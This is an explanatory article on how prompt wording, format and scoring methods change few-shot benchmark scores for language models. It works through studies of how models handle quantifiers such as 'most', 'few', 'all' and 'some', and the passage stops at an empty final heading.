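# How Prompt Wording Changes Few-Shot Benchmark Scores: Quantifiers, Paraphrases and Grammatical Errors

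## How a few-shot score is computed and where wording enters

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions or sentences, called items, each with a known correct answer. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right. To test a model on an item, an evaluator has to write some text around it, and the whole input is called the prompt. A few-shot prompt includes several solved examples before the item, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) popularized few-shot testing with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Few-shot prompting let the researchers test one model on dozens of tasks without retraining it for each.

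A benchmark fixes the items and the answers but often leaves the rest of the prompt to the evaluator. Scores change when that text changes, even when a human reader would see no difference in the question. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or score when the wording changes but the correct answer stays the same.

Wording is only one of several choices that affect a score, and together they can change it a lot. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such tests, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. For Meta's Llama3-8B, they found 60.2% on a public leaderboard and 78.6% on Meta's model card. Both tests used 25 solved examples, but they differed in how they presented the answer options and how they read off the model's answer.

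### Building a prompt

Gu and colleagues illustrate the process with a question, shortened here to "Which material makes up most of Earth's core: basalt, iron, magma or quartz?" The correct answer is iron.

The evaluator may begin the prompt with an instruction, a sentence that describes the task. Solved examples come next, and then the item. The examples and the item share a template, the fixed wording into which each is inserted. The table shows two common formats. A cloze prompt stops at a gap, which the model fills. A multiple-choice prompt lists the options with letters.

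| Part | Cloze prompt | Multiple-choice prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the science question. | Answer the science question with one letter. |
| Solved example | Question: Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? Answer: carbon dioxide | Question: Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? A. helium B. neon C. carbon dioxide D. argon Answer: C |
| Template | Question: [question] Answer: | Question: [question] A. [option] B. [option] C. [option] D. [option] Answer: |
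| Template with the item in it | Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core? Answer: | Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz Answer: |
| Correct completion | iron | B |

The cloze prompt does not have to contain a question. "Earth's core consists mostly of" would also work, and many of the older tests use plain sentences like that.

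Wording enters through every part of the table, but some edits change more of the prompt than others. An edit to the item appears once. An edit to the template appears in the item and in each solved example, so with five examples the changed word appears six times. The examples can also teach the model the format, so an odd template may do less harm in a few-shot prompt than in a zero-shot one.

Wording includes details as small as a space. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each option's letter, so that the "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" are the same token. They also use five hand-picked examples per task, with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters, and the plain words "Question:" and "Answer:" instead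 of elaborate instructions.

The choice between the two formats can change a score more than any paraphrase does. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested five models on ARC-Challenge without solved examples. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% with the cloze prompt to 72.4% with the multiple-choice prompt. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing gives with four options. GPT-NeoX-20B also fell to chance level, and on the easier half of the benchmark it fell from 72.4% to 26.5%. Biderman and colleagues concluded from its outputs that GPT-NeoX-20B was failing to follow the lettered format.

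### Reading off the answer

To score a cloze prompt, the evaluator usually appends each option to the prompt in turn, looks up the probability the model gives it, and takes the most likely option as the model's answer. The model generates no text. This method, called log-likelihood scoring, also works for multiple-choice prompts, where the options are only the answer letters.

Psycholinguists and many of the studies of quantifiers work with the same quantity under another name. The surprisal of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability in context:

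```
surprisal(w) = −log P(w | context)
```

A word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 in natural logarithms, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Likelier words have lower surprisal. An option *a* that runs over several tokens a₁ … aₙ gets the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional on the prompt *q* and on the tokens before it:

```
log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)
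```

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer options tend to have lower totals. Suppose the correct option is "iron and nickel", with token probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60. Their product is 0.06, which gives a log-likelihood of −2.81. If the wrong option, "quartz", is a single token with probability 0.08, its log-likelihood is −2.53, so it scores higher because it is shorter. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.94 for "iron and nickel" and leaves "quartz" at −2.53, so the correct option now scores higher.

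The division has its own costs. It can tip the balance towards long options, since the later tokens of a phrase are often easy to guess from the earlier ones and pull the average up. It also depends on the tokenizer. As EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out, two models can give every string exactly the same probability and still get different per-token scores because they cut the strings differently. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation program, therefore divides by the number of bytes. Another correction subtracts the log-likelihood the option has when the question is missing and only "Answer:" precedes it:

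```
log P(a | q) − log P(a | "Answer:")
```

This removes the advantage that options get from being made of common words. No rule is best on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared four of them on 15 models. Dividing by the number of characters gave every model its best score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, every model scored best when the log-likelihood of the option without the question was subtracted.

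Alternatively, an evaluator can let the model write a reply and extract the answer from it. The reply might be "iron", or "B", or a paragraph of reasoning that ends in one of them. Either a program searches the reply for a letter or matches its text against the correct answer, or a second language model, called an LLM judge, decides whether the reply is right. The same answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call this difficulty the "Key Problem". Evaluators often have to score written replies anyway, because many companies that offer models over the internet do not give out log-probabilities.

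With either method, the evaluator gets one answer per item, marks it right or wrong, and averages the results. Accuracy measures the effect of wording unevenly because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If a model gives the correct answer, "iron", a probability of 0.40 and "magma" 0.35, a new template that moves these to 0.37 and 0.39 makes the answer wrong. If the starting probabilities were 0.90 and 0.02, a much larger shift would leave the score unchanged. A benchmark with many close calls will therefore look more sensitive to wording than an easy one, even if wording moves the probabilities equally in both. Log-likelihood scoring also adds its own errors, which can be mistaken for sensitivity in the model.

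### What the quantifiers mean

Quantifiers are words or phrases, such as "all", "most", "some", "few" and "no", that indicate how much of a group a statement covers. They are useful for testing models because changing one can change whether a sentence is true, and because logicians have defined several of them exactly. The logician Dag Westerståhl, in *Generalized Quantifiers*, treats each as a relation between two sets. In "Most planets have moons", *A* is the set of planets and *B* is the set of things that have moons. The symbol *n* stands for the number of *A*s that are *B*, and *m* for the number that are not.

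| Sentence | Relation between the sets | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All *A* are *B* | *A* is a subset of *B* | m = 0 |
| Some *A* are *B* | *A* and *B* share at least one member | n > 0 |
| No *A* are *B* | *A* and *B* share no member | n = 0 |
| Most *A* are *B* | More *A*s lie inside *B* than outside it | n > m |

Six of the eight planets in the Solar System have moons, and Mercury and Venus have none, so n = 6 and m = 2. "Most planets have moons" and "some planets have moons" are therefore true, and the sentences with "all" and "no" are false. Things outside *A*, such as asteroids with moons, don't affect whether these sentences are true.

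Everyday usage sometimes differs from these definitions. By the table, "some planets are round" is true because all of them are, but a listener may take "some" to imply "not all" and call the sentence false. Whoever writes the answer key has to choose one of the two readings.

"Few" has no row in the table because no fixed number or share defines it. One could write it as n < c × (m + n), meaning that less than some share *c* of the *A*s are *B*, but *c* depends on what people expect. Three late flights out of thirty are few, but nobody would say that few flights crashed if three out of thirty did. So a test sentence with "few" has a clear correct answer only when the share is far from any plausible cut-off. "Few planets have moons" is clearly false if six out of eight have them, but two careful people could disagree if three out of eight do.

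### Edits that change the answer and edits that do not

Whether a changed score counts as prompt sensitivity depends on what the edit did to the correct answer.

Some edits change the correct answer. The answer to "Most planets have moons: true or false?" is "true", but replacing "most" with "no" makes it "false". A model that processes both sentences correctly should change its output. The evaluator therefore has to update the answer key, because otherwise a lower score could mean that the model processed the new word correctly. Even with the updated key, the score may differ because sentences with "no" may be harder than sentences with "most".

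A paraphrase keeps the question's meaning and correct answer. For example, "What does Earth's core mainly consist of?" means the same as the original question, and the answer is still iron. A model that relied only on meaning would give the same answer to both, so a change in score comes from the wording, apart from the sampling error in any score based on a limited number of items.

The remaining kind of edit adds spelling or grammatical errors but leaves the question understandable, as in "Wich material make up most of Earths core?" The answer is still iron. A lower score here is also prompt sensitivity, but it is a less serious fault than failing on a clean paraphrase, because the errors remove some information and people also read misspelt text more slowly.

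Edits meant to change only a question's wording sometimes change the question itself. A typing error that turns "now" into "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. A paraphrase can give away the answer or make the question vaguer. Studies that generate thousands of variants by machine therefore need to check that the original answer is still correct, and the quality of that check determines how much of the measured change researchers can attribute to wording.

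### How the GPT-3 paper chose its prompts

Much of present practice goes back to Brown and colleagues, who made their choices task by task. They drew the solved examples at random from each task's training data. If a task had a separate development set, they tried several numbers of examples on it and used the best one for the final test. They scored most multiple-choice tasks by log-likelihood per token. For three benchmarks (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams), they subtracted the log-likelihood of the option without the question, because that raised the development score. For free-text answers they used beam search, a method that tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most likely one.

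The templates in Brown and colleagues' appendix vary in format. One task's prompt opens with the title "Final Exam with Answer Key", others with a bare "Q:" or a lower-case "question:". The zero-shot translation prompt asks in words for a translation, while the few-shot prompt puts an equals sign between each sentence and its translation. The zero-shot and few-shot translation scores therefore come from prompts that differ in wording as well as in the number of examples. On WiC, where the model must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings and found none that worked well. The test score was 49.4%, and guessing gives 50%.

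Brown and colleagues' clearest example of a format changing a score is LAMBADA, a benchmark of book passages in which the model has to supply the last word. Nothing in an ordinary passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so a language model also gives probability to words that would merely continue the sentence. They rewrote the task as fill-in-the-blank. The prompt began with "Fill in blank:", showed each passage with a gap for its last word, and gave the missing word after an arrow. With 15 solved examples in this form, GPT-3 scored 86.4%. Its zero-shot score was 76.2%, and the best earlier system scored 68.0%.

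The prompt does not explain all of the lead over the earlier system. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) lists other departures from standard practice, including a different variant of the dataset and test passages in GPT-3's training data. It gives the share of these passages as 57%, but in Brown and colleagues' table 57% is the share that was clean. GPT-3 still scored 86.0% on the clean passages, so memorised text probably explains little of the result.

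The same table has a better comparison, a second LAMBADA entry without the blanks, where GPT-3 scored 77.8% on the same 5,153 passages. The fill-in-the-blank format therefore added about 8.6 points, and most of the gain over the zero-shot score seems to come from the format rather than the examples themselves. The format needed several examples to work. With only one, GPT-3 fell to 72.5%, and all eight model sizes that Brown and colleagues tested did worse than with none. The smallest model still did worse with 15 examples, scoring 22.0% compared with 42.7% zero-shot, although 15 examples raised the largest model's score by ten points.

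## Sentence pairs that differ only in "most" or "few"

Replacing "most" with "few" changes the correct answer, so a model that takes the quantifier into account should predict different words after it. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, ran this test on 22 language models, including GPT-3. All of them did badly after "few", and larger models mostly did worse than smaller ones of the same family. This pattern, called inverse scaling, is unusual because scores on most benchmarks rise with model size. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities with a different comparison and found that larger models take more account of "few".

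### The sentences

Michaelov and Bergen used 120 sentence frames. Each frame has a typical ending and an atypical one, and combines both with two pairs of quantifiers, which gives eight sentences per frame and 960 in all. One frame looks like this:

| Quantifier | Typical ending | Atypical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Most-type | Most squirrels gather nuts | Most squirrels gather nails |
| Few-type | Few squirrels gather nuts | Few squirrels gather nails |
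| Most-type | Squirrels often gather nuts | Squirrels often gather nails |
| Few-type | Squirrels rarely gather nuts | Squirrels rarely gather nails |

Every frame has "often" and "rarely" in its second half. The pair in the first half varies, for example "almost all" and "almost no", or "lots of" and "hardly any". The prompt is only the start of the sentence, such as "Few squirrels gather", without an instruction or solved examples.

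Michaelov and Bergen expected few-type quantifiers to be hard because words like "squirrels", "gather" and "nuts" tend to occur together whatever comes before them, and because few-type expressions are rare. In WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, 4.7% of sentences contain a most-type expression from their list and 0.7% contain a few-type one.

### The brain-response study behind them

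The sentences come from experiments on human readers that Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas published in 2010. They recorded the N400, a negative swing in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The swing is smaller when the context makes the word easier to process, so researchers often compare it with a model's surprisal.

Typical endings produced a smaller N400 than atypical ones, even after "few". But when readers rated the finished sentences, they found the atypical ending more plausible after a few-type quantifier. Readers therefore took the quantifier fully into account in their ratings, but not in their brain response a fraction of a second after the word.

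In *Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences*, Freunberger and Nieuwland (2016) found that typical words, such as "nuts", produced a larger N400 after few-type quantifiers than after most-type ones, while atypical words, such as "nails", produced about the same N400 after both. So "few" made "nuts" harder to process, but still easier than "nails".

Later experiments found stronger effects. In 2015 Urbach and colleagues added a sentence of context, for example describing an unusual toddler before "Few children prefer sweets". The N400 then matched the quantifier's meaning more closely, but only when readers did not have to judge plausibility. Freunberger and Nieuwland played recordings instead of showing words one at a time on a screen. Listeners heard that practically all or practically no postmen prefer delivering mail in good or bad weather. The word that made the sentence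 true produced a smaller N400 after both quantifiers. An earlier reading experiment with the same sentences had found this only when the word was highly predictable.

Before the 2023 study, *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2020) ran Urbach and Kutas's sentences through two recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model. Both networks gave typical words lower surprisal than atypical ones, in line with the N400. But neither showed a significant difference in the surprisal of typical words between "most" and "few" sentences, whereas the human readers' responses to those words did differ significantly.

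### Accuracy and sensitivity

In the 2023 study, Michaelov and Bergen scored endings by log-likelihood without correcting for length, so the ending with the lower surprisal counted as the model's answer. The answer key follows the human plausibility ratings, so "nuts" is correct after "most" and "nails" is correct after "few". Each frame has two pairs of endings for each type of quantifier, so each accuracy figure is based on 240 comparisons.

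They also measured sensitivity, the share of matched cases in which the model is right after both quantifiers. A model has to rank "nuts" first after "most" and "nails" first after "few" to get one sensitivity point. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy for either quantifier and 25% sensitivity.

The table lists the smallest and largest model of each family. InstructGPT is GPT-3 with further training on responses that people wrote or rated highly.

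| Model | Parameters | Accuracy after most-type | Accuracy after few-type | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 85.0% | 14.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 94.2% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 82.9% | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-J (same series) | 6 billion | 96.3% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| OPT | 125 million | 86.7% | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 91.7% | 9.2% | 1.7% |
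| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 97.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| InstructGPT | 2.7 billion | 82.9% | 17.9% | 5.0% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 97.5% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Few-type accuracy generally fell as models grew, though OPT improved slightly between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. No model did better after few-type quantifiers than a model two or more sizes below it in the same family. Sensitivity never rose above 5.0% and followed no clear trend with size.

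A model can be right after "few" without responding to "few" at all, if it ranks "nails" first in both sentences. Because each percentage is a count out of 240, the three scores are enough to work out how often each model did this:

| Model | Typical word first both times | Atypical word first both times | Switched correctly | Switched the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million | 201 | 31 | 3 | 5 |
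| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 217 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 216 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 228 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| InstructGPT, 2.7 billion | 187 | 31 | 12 | 10 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 229 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The smallest GPT-2 was right after few-type quantifiers 34 times, but in 31 of those cases it also ranked the odd word first after the most-type quantifier. Small models are marked correct in such cases because they don't know facts like what squirrels gather. Between the smallest and largest GPT-3, correct answers after few-type quantifiers fell from 22 to 9, but the number of cases where the model correctly switched words between the two quantifiers rose from 4 to 6. All of the decline came from cases where the small model ranked the odd word first after both quantifiers.

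The sensitivity score also seems to need a correction for noise. The smallest InstructGPT has the highest sensitivity, 5.0%, with 12 correct switches, but it switched the wrong way 10 times. Much of its score could be luck on pairs where the two endings were nearly tied.

### Adding a full stop

"Few farmers grow crops" is implausible as a complete sentence, but when the model has only reached "crops", the sentence could still continue sensibly with "in the winter". In a second experiment, Michaelov and Bergen therefore added a full stop after each ending and included the full stop's surprisal in the total, so that the measurement covered a finished sentence.

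Accuracy after few-type quantifiers rose in all 22 models but remained low. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters went from 3.8% to 6.7%, and the largest InstructGPT from 4.2% to 11.2%. Larger models still did worse overall. The two largest OpenAI models did a little better than the next size down. Michaelov and Bergen, who had no access to models above 175 billion parameters, left open whether this was a fluctuation or the start of a recovery at larger scales.

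Part of the improvement may be unrelated to quantifiers. Accuracy after most-type quantifiers fell in 20 of the models and rose in none, which would be expected if the full stop slightly favoured atypical words regardless of the quantifier. Perhaps writers are more likely to continue the sentence after "squirrels gather nuts" than after an odd phrase.

The full stop does seem to have made the largest InstructGPT respond to the quantifier, though. Maximum sensitivity across the models rose to 7.5%, which both the largest and smallest InstructGPT reached. Both switched correctly 18 times, but the smallest also switched the wrong way 14 times, while the largest never did. Their equal sensitivity scores therefore don't show that the smallest model was mostly wavering.

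### Gupta's reanalysis

Gupta reused the log-probabilities that Michaelov and Bergen had released, without running any new models, and added a control to their test. The control used the same endings without a quantifier, as in "Postmen carry mail" and "Postmen carry oil". He then counted how often each model assigned a higher probability to the typical word, and how often to the atypical one. The curves looked almost identical to those with quantifiers. Larger models favored the typical word more often, whether the sentence began with "most", "few" or neither.

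Gupta concluded that the original accuracy measures typicality instead of comprehension of quantifiers. He also objected to the choice of endings, because "oil" is only one of many things that postmen don't carry, and "fish" would have worked as well. GPT-2 Large (about 760 million parameters) assigns "fish" an even lower probability than "oil".

Gupta's second point can be taken further. A competent speaker could complete "Few postmen carry" with any of thousands of unusual objects, so the probability has to be spread over all of them. "Mail" is a single word that fits many sensible continuations, such as "Few postmen carry mail on Sundays". A model could therefore handle "few" correctly and still give "mail" a higher probability than "oil".

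Another of Gupta's objections is less convincing. He reports that the supposedly typical word is not among GPT-2 Large's 100 most likely continuations for any sentence in the dataset. That is hard to believe for "mail" after "postmen carry", and a mismatch in how the space before the word was tokenised could have produced this result. The objection also matters little, since the original test depends only on which of two words is more likely.

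Gupta's own test keeps the last word fixed and changes the quantifier. "Mail" should be less likely after "few" than after "most", and "oil" should be more likely. In terms of surprisal *S*:

```
typical word:     S(mail | Most postmen carry) < S(mail | Few postmen carry)
atypical word:    S(oil  | Most postmen carry) > S(oil  | Few postmen carry)
```

He divides surprisal by the number of tokens, which the original study did not do. This slightly changes comparisons between two different words, but it cannot affect comparisons within these pairs, because the same word is measured in both sentences.

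### One frame, two verdicts

The following probabilities are invented. They show how a model can fail one test and pass the other on the same frame.

| Prompt | P(nuts) | P(nails) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most squirrels gather | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 to 1 |
| Few squirrels gather | 0.12 | 0.002 | 60 to 1 |

Changing "most" to "few" lowered the probability of "nuts" from 0.30 to 0.12 and raised that of "nails" from 0.001 to 0.002. By the original definition, the model is right after "most" because "nuts" is more likely than "nails". It is wrong after "few" because "nuts" is still far more likely, so it gets no sensitivity point. By Gupta's definition, it is right both times because both probabilities changed in the right direction.

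The model would pass the original test only if "few" cut the ratio from 300 to below 1. Suppose a larger model has learned more about squirrels and gives ratios of 4,000 to 1 after "most" and 500 to 1 after "few". The quantifier now changes the ratio eightfold instead of fivefold, which is a larger effect, but the ratio after "few" is much further from 1 than before. Few-type accuracy can therefore fall as models get larger, even while their response to "few" gets stronger.

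### How much of each claim holds up

On Gupta's fixed-word test, accuracy rose with model size and reached about 61% for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Chance is 50%. A model that made every word less likely after "few" would also score 50%, because it would pass on all the typical words and fail on all the atypical ones. This is useful because such general shifts do happen. In one experiment, the smaller of the two recurrent networks from 2020 gave higher surprisal overall after few-type quantifiers.

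The 960 sentences yield 480 comparisons per model, so 61% is unlikely to be due to chance, even if comparisons within a frame are not fully independent. The result is still weak. If the model got some comparisons right because of the quantifier and guessed the rest, the quantifier would account for only 22% of all comparisons (22 plus half of the remaining 78 is 61). The test also counts only the direction of a change, so a shift from 0.30 to 0.29 scores the same as one from 0.30 to 0.03.

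Gupta's other new result is less secure. He compared each sentence with a version that had no quantifier. He assumed that "mail" should be more likely and "oil" less likely after "Most postmen carry" than after "Postmen carry", and that "few" should have the opposite effect. Accuracy rose with model size for "few" and fell for "most", with scores around 50% to 60%. Gupta reads this as inverse scaling for "most".

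But it isn't clear that "most" should have that effect. "Postmen carry mail" already describes what postmen typically do. Adding "most" allows for exceptions, and people tend to mention exceptions when there is some doubt. A model that had learned this could well give "mail" a slightly lower probability after "Most postmen carry", and the test would count that as an error. The falling score is therefore weak evidence that larger models understand "most" less well, since the test's expected answers may be wrong.

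Michaelov and Bergen were right that the models ranked "nuts" above "nails" after "few", and that the larger ones did so more consistently. They had already suggested that larger models were becoming more responsive to typicality while their response to quantifiers stayed low, which also fits Gupta's control. But their subtitle is wrong if it means that models get worse at handling "few" as they grow, because the counts from their own results and Gupta's fixed-word test both indicate that larger GPT-3 models handle it better.

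They also argued that as models get larger, their predictions look more like people's immediate reactions while reading, which can conflict with people's considered judgements. A system trained to produce probable text, they concluded, may not produce plausible text. The comparison with readers is reasonable, but it depends on the test and on how the sentences are presented. Urbach and Kutas's readers would fail the original accuracy test, because "nuts" produced a smaller N400 than "nails" after "few", but they would pass Gupta's test on the typical words, because "nuts" produced a larger N400 after "few" than after "most". The later experiments found that context or speech can bring people's immediate reactions closer to their judgements, and neither study gave the models any such context.

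### "All" and "some" in 2026

The models in this dispute are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and none of the 22 is close to current systems. Newer work is mostly on other quantifiers and on models that accept images as well as text.

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) adapts a developmental experiment from 2002. In the original, adults and children from the age of four learned that "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears" had an unfamiliar property, then decided whether a particular bear had it. They extended the property most readily after "all", less readily after the plain statement about "bears", which linguists call a generic, and least readily after "some".

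Padmanabhan and colleagues began with ten open models of up to about 8 billion parameters and gave them two preliminary tests. The first checked whether a model could recognise what was in a picture, and the second checked whether it could handle "all" and "some" when given the numbers. A text item might describe 20 blocks, 12 red and 8 blue, and ask whether all or some of them are red. The second test had 900 text items and 840 items with pictures.

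In the text version, every model was nearly perfect at answering "no" when only some of the blocks had the colour in question, but many scored at or below chance when all the blocks had it and the answer was "yes". These models tended to answer "no" to questions with "all", so a test with only mixed sets would have made them seem to understand the word. Similarly, GPT-3's score of 97.5% after "most" is misleading without its score after "few". Only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL were close to perfect in every condition.

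In the main experiment, Padmanabhan and colleagues told those two models, for instance, that all bears have the "T9 hormone", an invented property, and asked whether a particular bear has it. They measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no", adding up variants such as "Yes" and "yes" so that capitalization and spacing would not affect the result. They combined 100 categories with 40 pairings of template and property, which made 12,000 text items and 60,000 with images. On average, both models gave "yes" the highest probability after "all", followed by the generic and then "some", as people do.

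The models also represented sentences partly by meaning. In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, the internal activity for sentences with "every" was close to that for sentences with "all", and the same was true of "certain" and "some". This makes it less likely that the models were reacting only to particular words, although Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test whether these similarities caused the models' answers.

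So a small recent model can respond to a quantifier in roughly the way people do, but this finding covers only the two models, out of ten, that passed a demanding selection. The task was also easier than the squirrel sentences in one respect. Nobody has prior beliefs about the T9 hormone, so the quantifier didn't conflict with world knowledge, whereas "few" in "Few squirrels gather" conflicts with what the model has learned about squirrels and nuts.

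### The missing test of "few"

There appears to be no published test of "most" and "few" sentence pairs on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether a current model would still rank "nuts" above "nails" after "few", or how it would do on Gupta's version. Models in the GPT-3-era tests were never asked directly which of the two sentences is more plausible, so the old scores also give little evidence of how a current model would answer that question.

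The closest recent work is *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* by Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025). They showed pictures of 100 black squares and white circles to 240 people and five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. The people and models each completed a sentence about the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", and estimated the share of squares. The experiment ran in six languages.

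However, "a few" is a poor substitute for "few". *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), a study of vague quantifiers in image models, points out that "a few people were at the party" draws attention to the people who came, while "few people were at the party" draws attention to those who stayed away. Only "few" has the negative force that caused the trouble in the squirrel sentences.

Montero and colleagues did find that people used "most" differently from the two models trained to reason at length before answering, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V. Both models judged the share of squares fairly accurately, and o4-mini put the four quantifiers in the same order as people generally did. But in all six languages, people's use of "most" peaked when they estimated the share of squares at 91% to 100%, while the two models' use peaked somewhere between 51% and 70%, much closer to the logician's threshold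 of just over half.

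## Changing the quantifier in a cloze template while the answer key stays fixed

In the squirrel sentences, the correct ending changed with the quantifier, but another kind of test changes the quantifier and keeps the same answer key. The model completes "Most strawberries are ___", and the evaluator checks its words against a list of properties, such as "red" and "edible". The evaluator then starts the sentence with "all", "some" or no quantifier and scores the new completions against the same list. Researchers have used this design to find out what a model knows about strawberries, treating the quantifier as one more choice of wording. But the quantifier also affects which of the listed words make the sentence true.

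### The answer key

In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) ran this test on two sizes of BERT, an older Google model. BERT fills a gap anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-type models predict each word only from the words before it.

The properties come from a 2005 dataset by Ken McRae and colleagues, who asked 725 people to name important features of 541 everyday things. Apidianaki and Garí Soler kept only the features that consist of a single adjective, which left 509 nouns with 1,592 properties, about three per noun.

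A second dataset, by Aurélie Herbelot and Eva Maria Vecchi, records how many things of a given kind have each property. Three native English speakers labelled each noun-property pair "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all". They often disagreed. For example, they chose "all", "most" and "some" for "colourful" balloons, and "most", "some" and "no" for "round" balloons. The answer key for "balloon" includes both adjectives despite this disagreement.

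Apidianaki and Garí Soler used these labels to divide the answer key. A property counts as prototypical if at least two speakers chose "all", or if their choices combined "all" and "most". Only about half of the pairs meet that standard. The rest are pairs such as "red" and "apple", since apples can also be green or yellow.

### Scores for eleven templates

Apidianaki and Garí Soler wrote eleven templates. Eight have no quantifier. These are "a balloon is ___" and "balloons are ___", plus versions of each with "usually", "generally" or "can be". The other three begin with "most balloons", "all balloons" and "some balloons". None uses "few" or "no".

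Apidianaki and Garí Soler took BERT's ten most likely words for the gap and counted a noun as correct if any of them was on the noun's list of properties. The larger BERT did best with "most", finding a listed property for 287 of the 509 nouns (56.4%). The smaller one did best with "balloons are usually ___", finding one for 222 (43.6%). They show the other templates' scores only as curves, but report that plural templates generally beat singular ones, perhaps because the plurals are more natural English. "Apples are red" occurs 919 times in Google's collection of web phrases and "an apple is red" 278 times. With "a balloon is usually ___" and "a balloon can be ___", the larger BERT did worse than a simple list of the words that most often precede the noun in that collection.

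In *Visualizing the Obvious*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) reused the eleven templates and reported a score for each. They tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large (a BERT-type model with improved training), GPT-2 and ViLT, which takes pictures of the object as well as text. The test used 50 nouns from another dataset, which lists an average of 6.6 properties per noun. The models ranked only the adjectives in the dataset, not their whole vocabulary. The table gives top-ten recall, the percentage of a noun's listed properties that the model ranks among its first ten, averaged over the nouns.

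| Template | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | ViLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a motorcycle is ___ | 17.3 | 23.6 | 27.5 | 18.2 |
| motorcycles are ___ | 21.9 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| a motorcycle is usually ___ | 24.5 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 18.7 |
| motorcycles are usually ___ | 27.6 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| a motorcycle is generally ___ | 23.6 | 27.9 | 29.2 | 19.4 |
| motorcycles are generally ___ | 26.7 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
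| a motorcycle can be ___ | 23.9 | 22.7 | 24.7 | 14.1 |
| motorcycles can be ___ | 26.4 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 14.2 |
| most motorcycles are ___ | 27.3 | 25.7 | 33.4 | 20.8 |
| all motorcycles are ___ | 20.5 | 13.5 | 31.3 | 20.4 |
| some motorcycles are ___ | 21.5 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 17.2 |

Each model's best and worst templates differ by 10 to 15 points, and the best template varies by model. "Most" beats "all" for every model, by 12.2 points for RoBERTa, 6.8 for BERT, 2.1 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for ViLT. If the 50 nouns are typical of the dataset, together they have about 330 properties, so one point is roughly three properties. RoBERTa's gap is too large to dismiss, but GPT-2's and ViLT's could easily be due to chance.

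The best template also depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues chose "most" for GPT-2 because it had the best average across three measures. One of these is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of each correct answer, so first place counts 1 and second place 0.5. On that measure alone, "motorcycles are generally ___" scores highest, 0.128 to 0.122.

Ranking a short list of adjectives is easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary. In Yang and colleagues' test, which used a short list, BERT-large with "most" had a property listed for the noun in its top five for 60.3% of the 509 nouns in the first dataset. In Apidianaki and Garí Soler's test, which allowed any word, BERT-large with the same template reached 56.4%, even counting its top ten.

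Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3, but with only one prompt, so there are no GPT-3 scores by quantifier. The prompt gave one solved example, about a kiwi, and then asked for ten adjectives describing a noun. On a set of 109 nouns with a typical colour, GPT-3's first answer was right for 74.3%, compared with 48.6% for RoBERTa and 44.0% for BERT and GPT-2. But it described 20 different nouns as "tart, acidic, sweet, juicy, smooth", in that order. These are the first five adjectives in the kiwi example, so GPT-3 seems to have copied the example instead of describing the noun. Most of the 20 nouns are fruits, but they include "cap" and "cape".

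### When a lower score is correct

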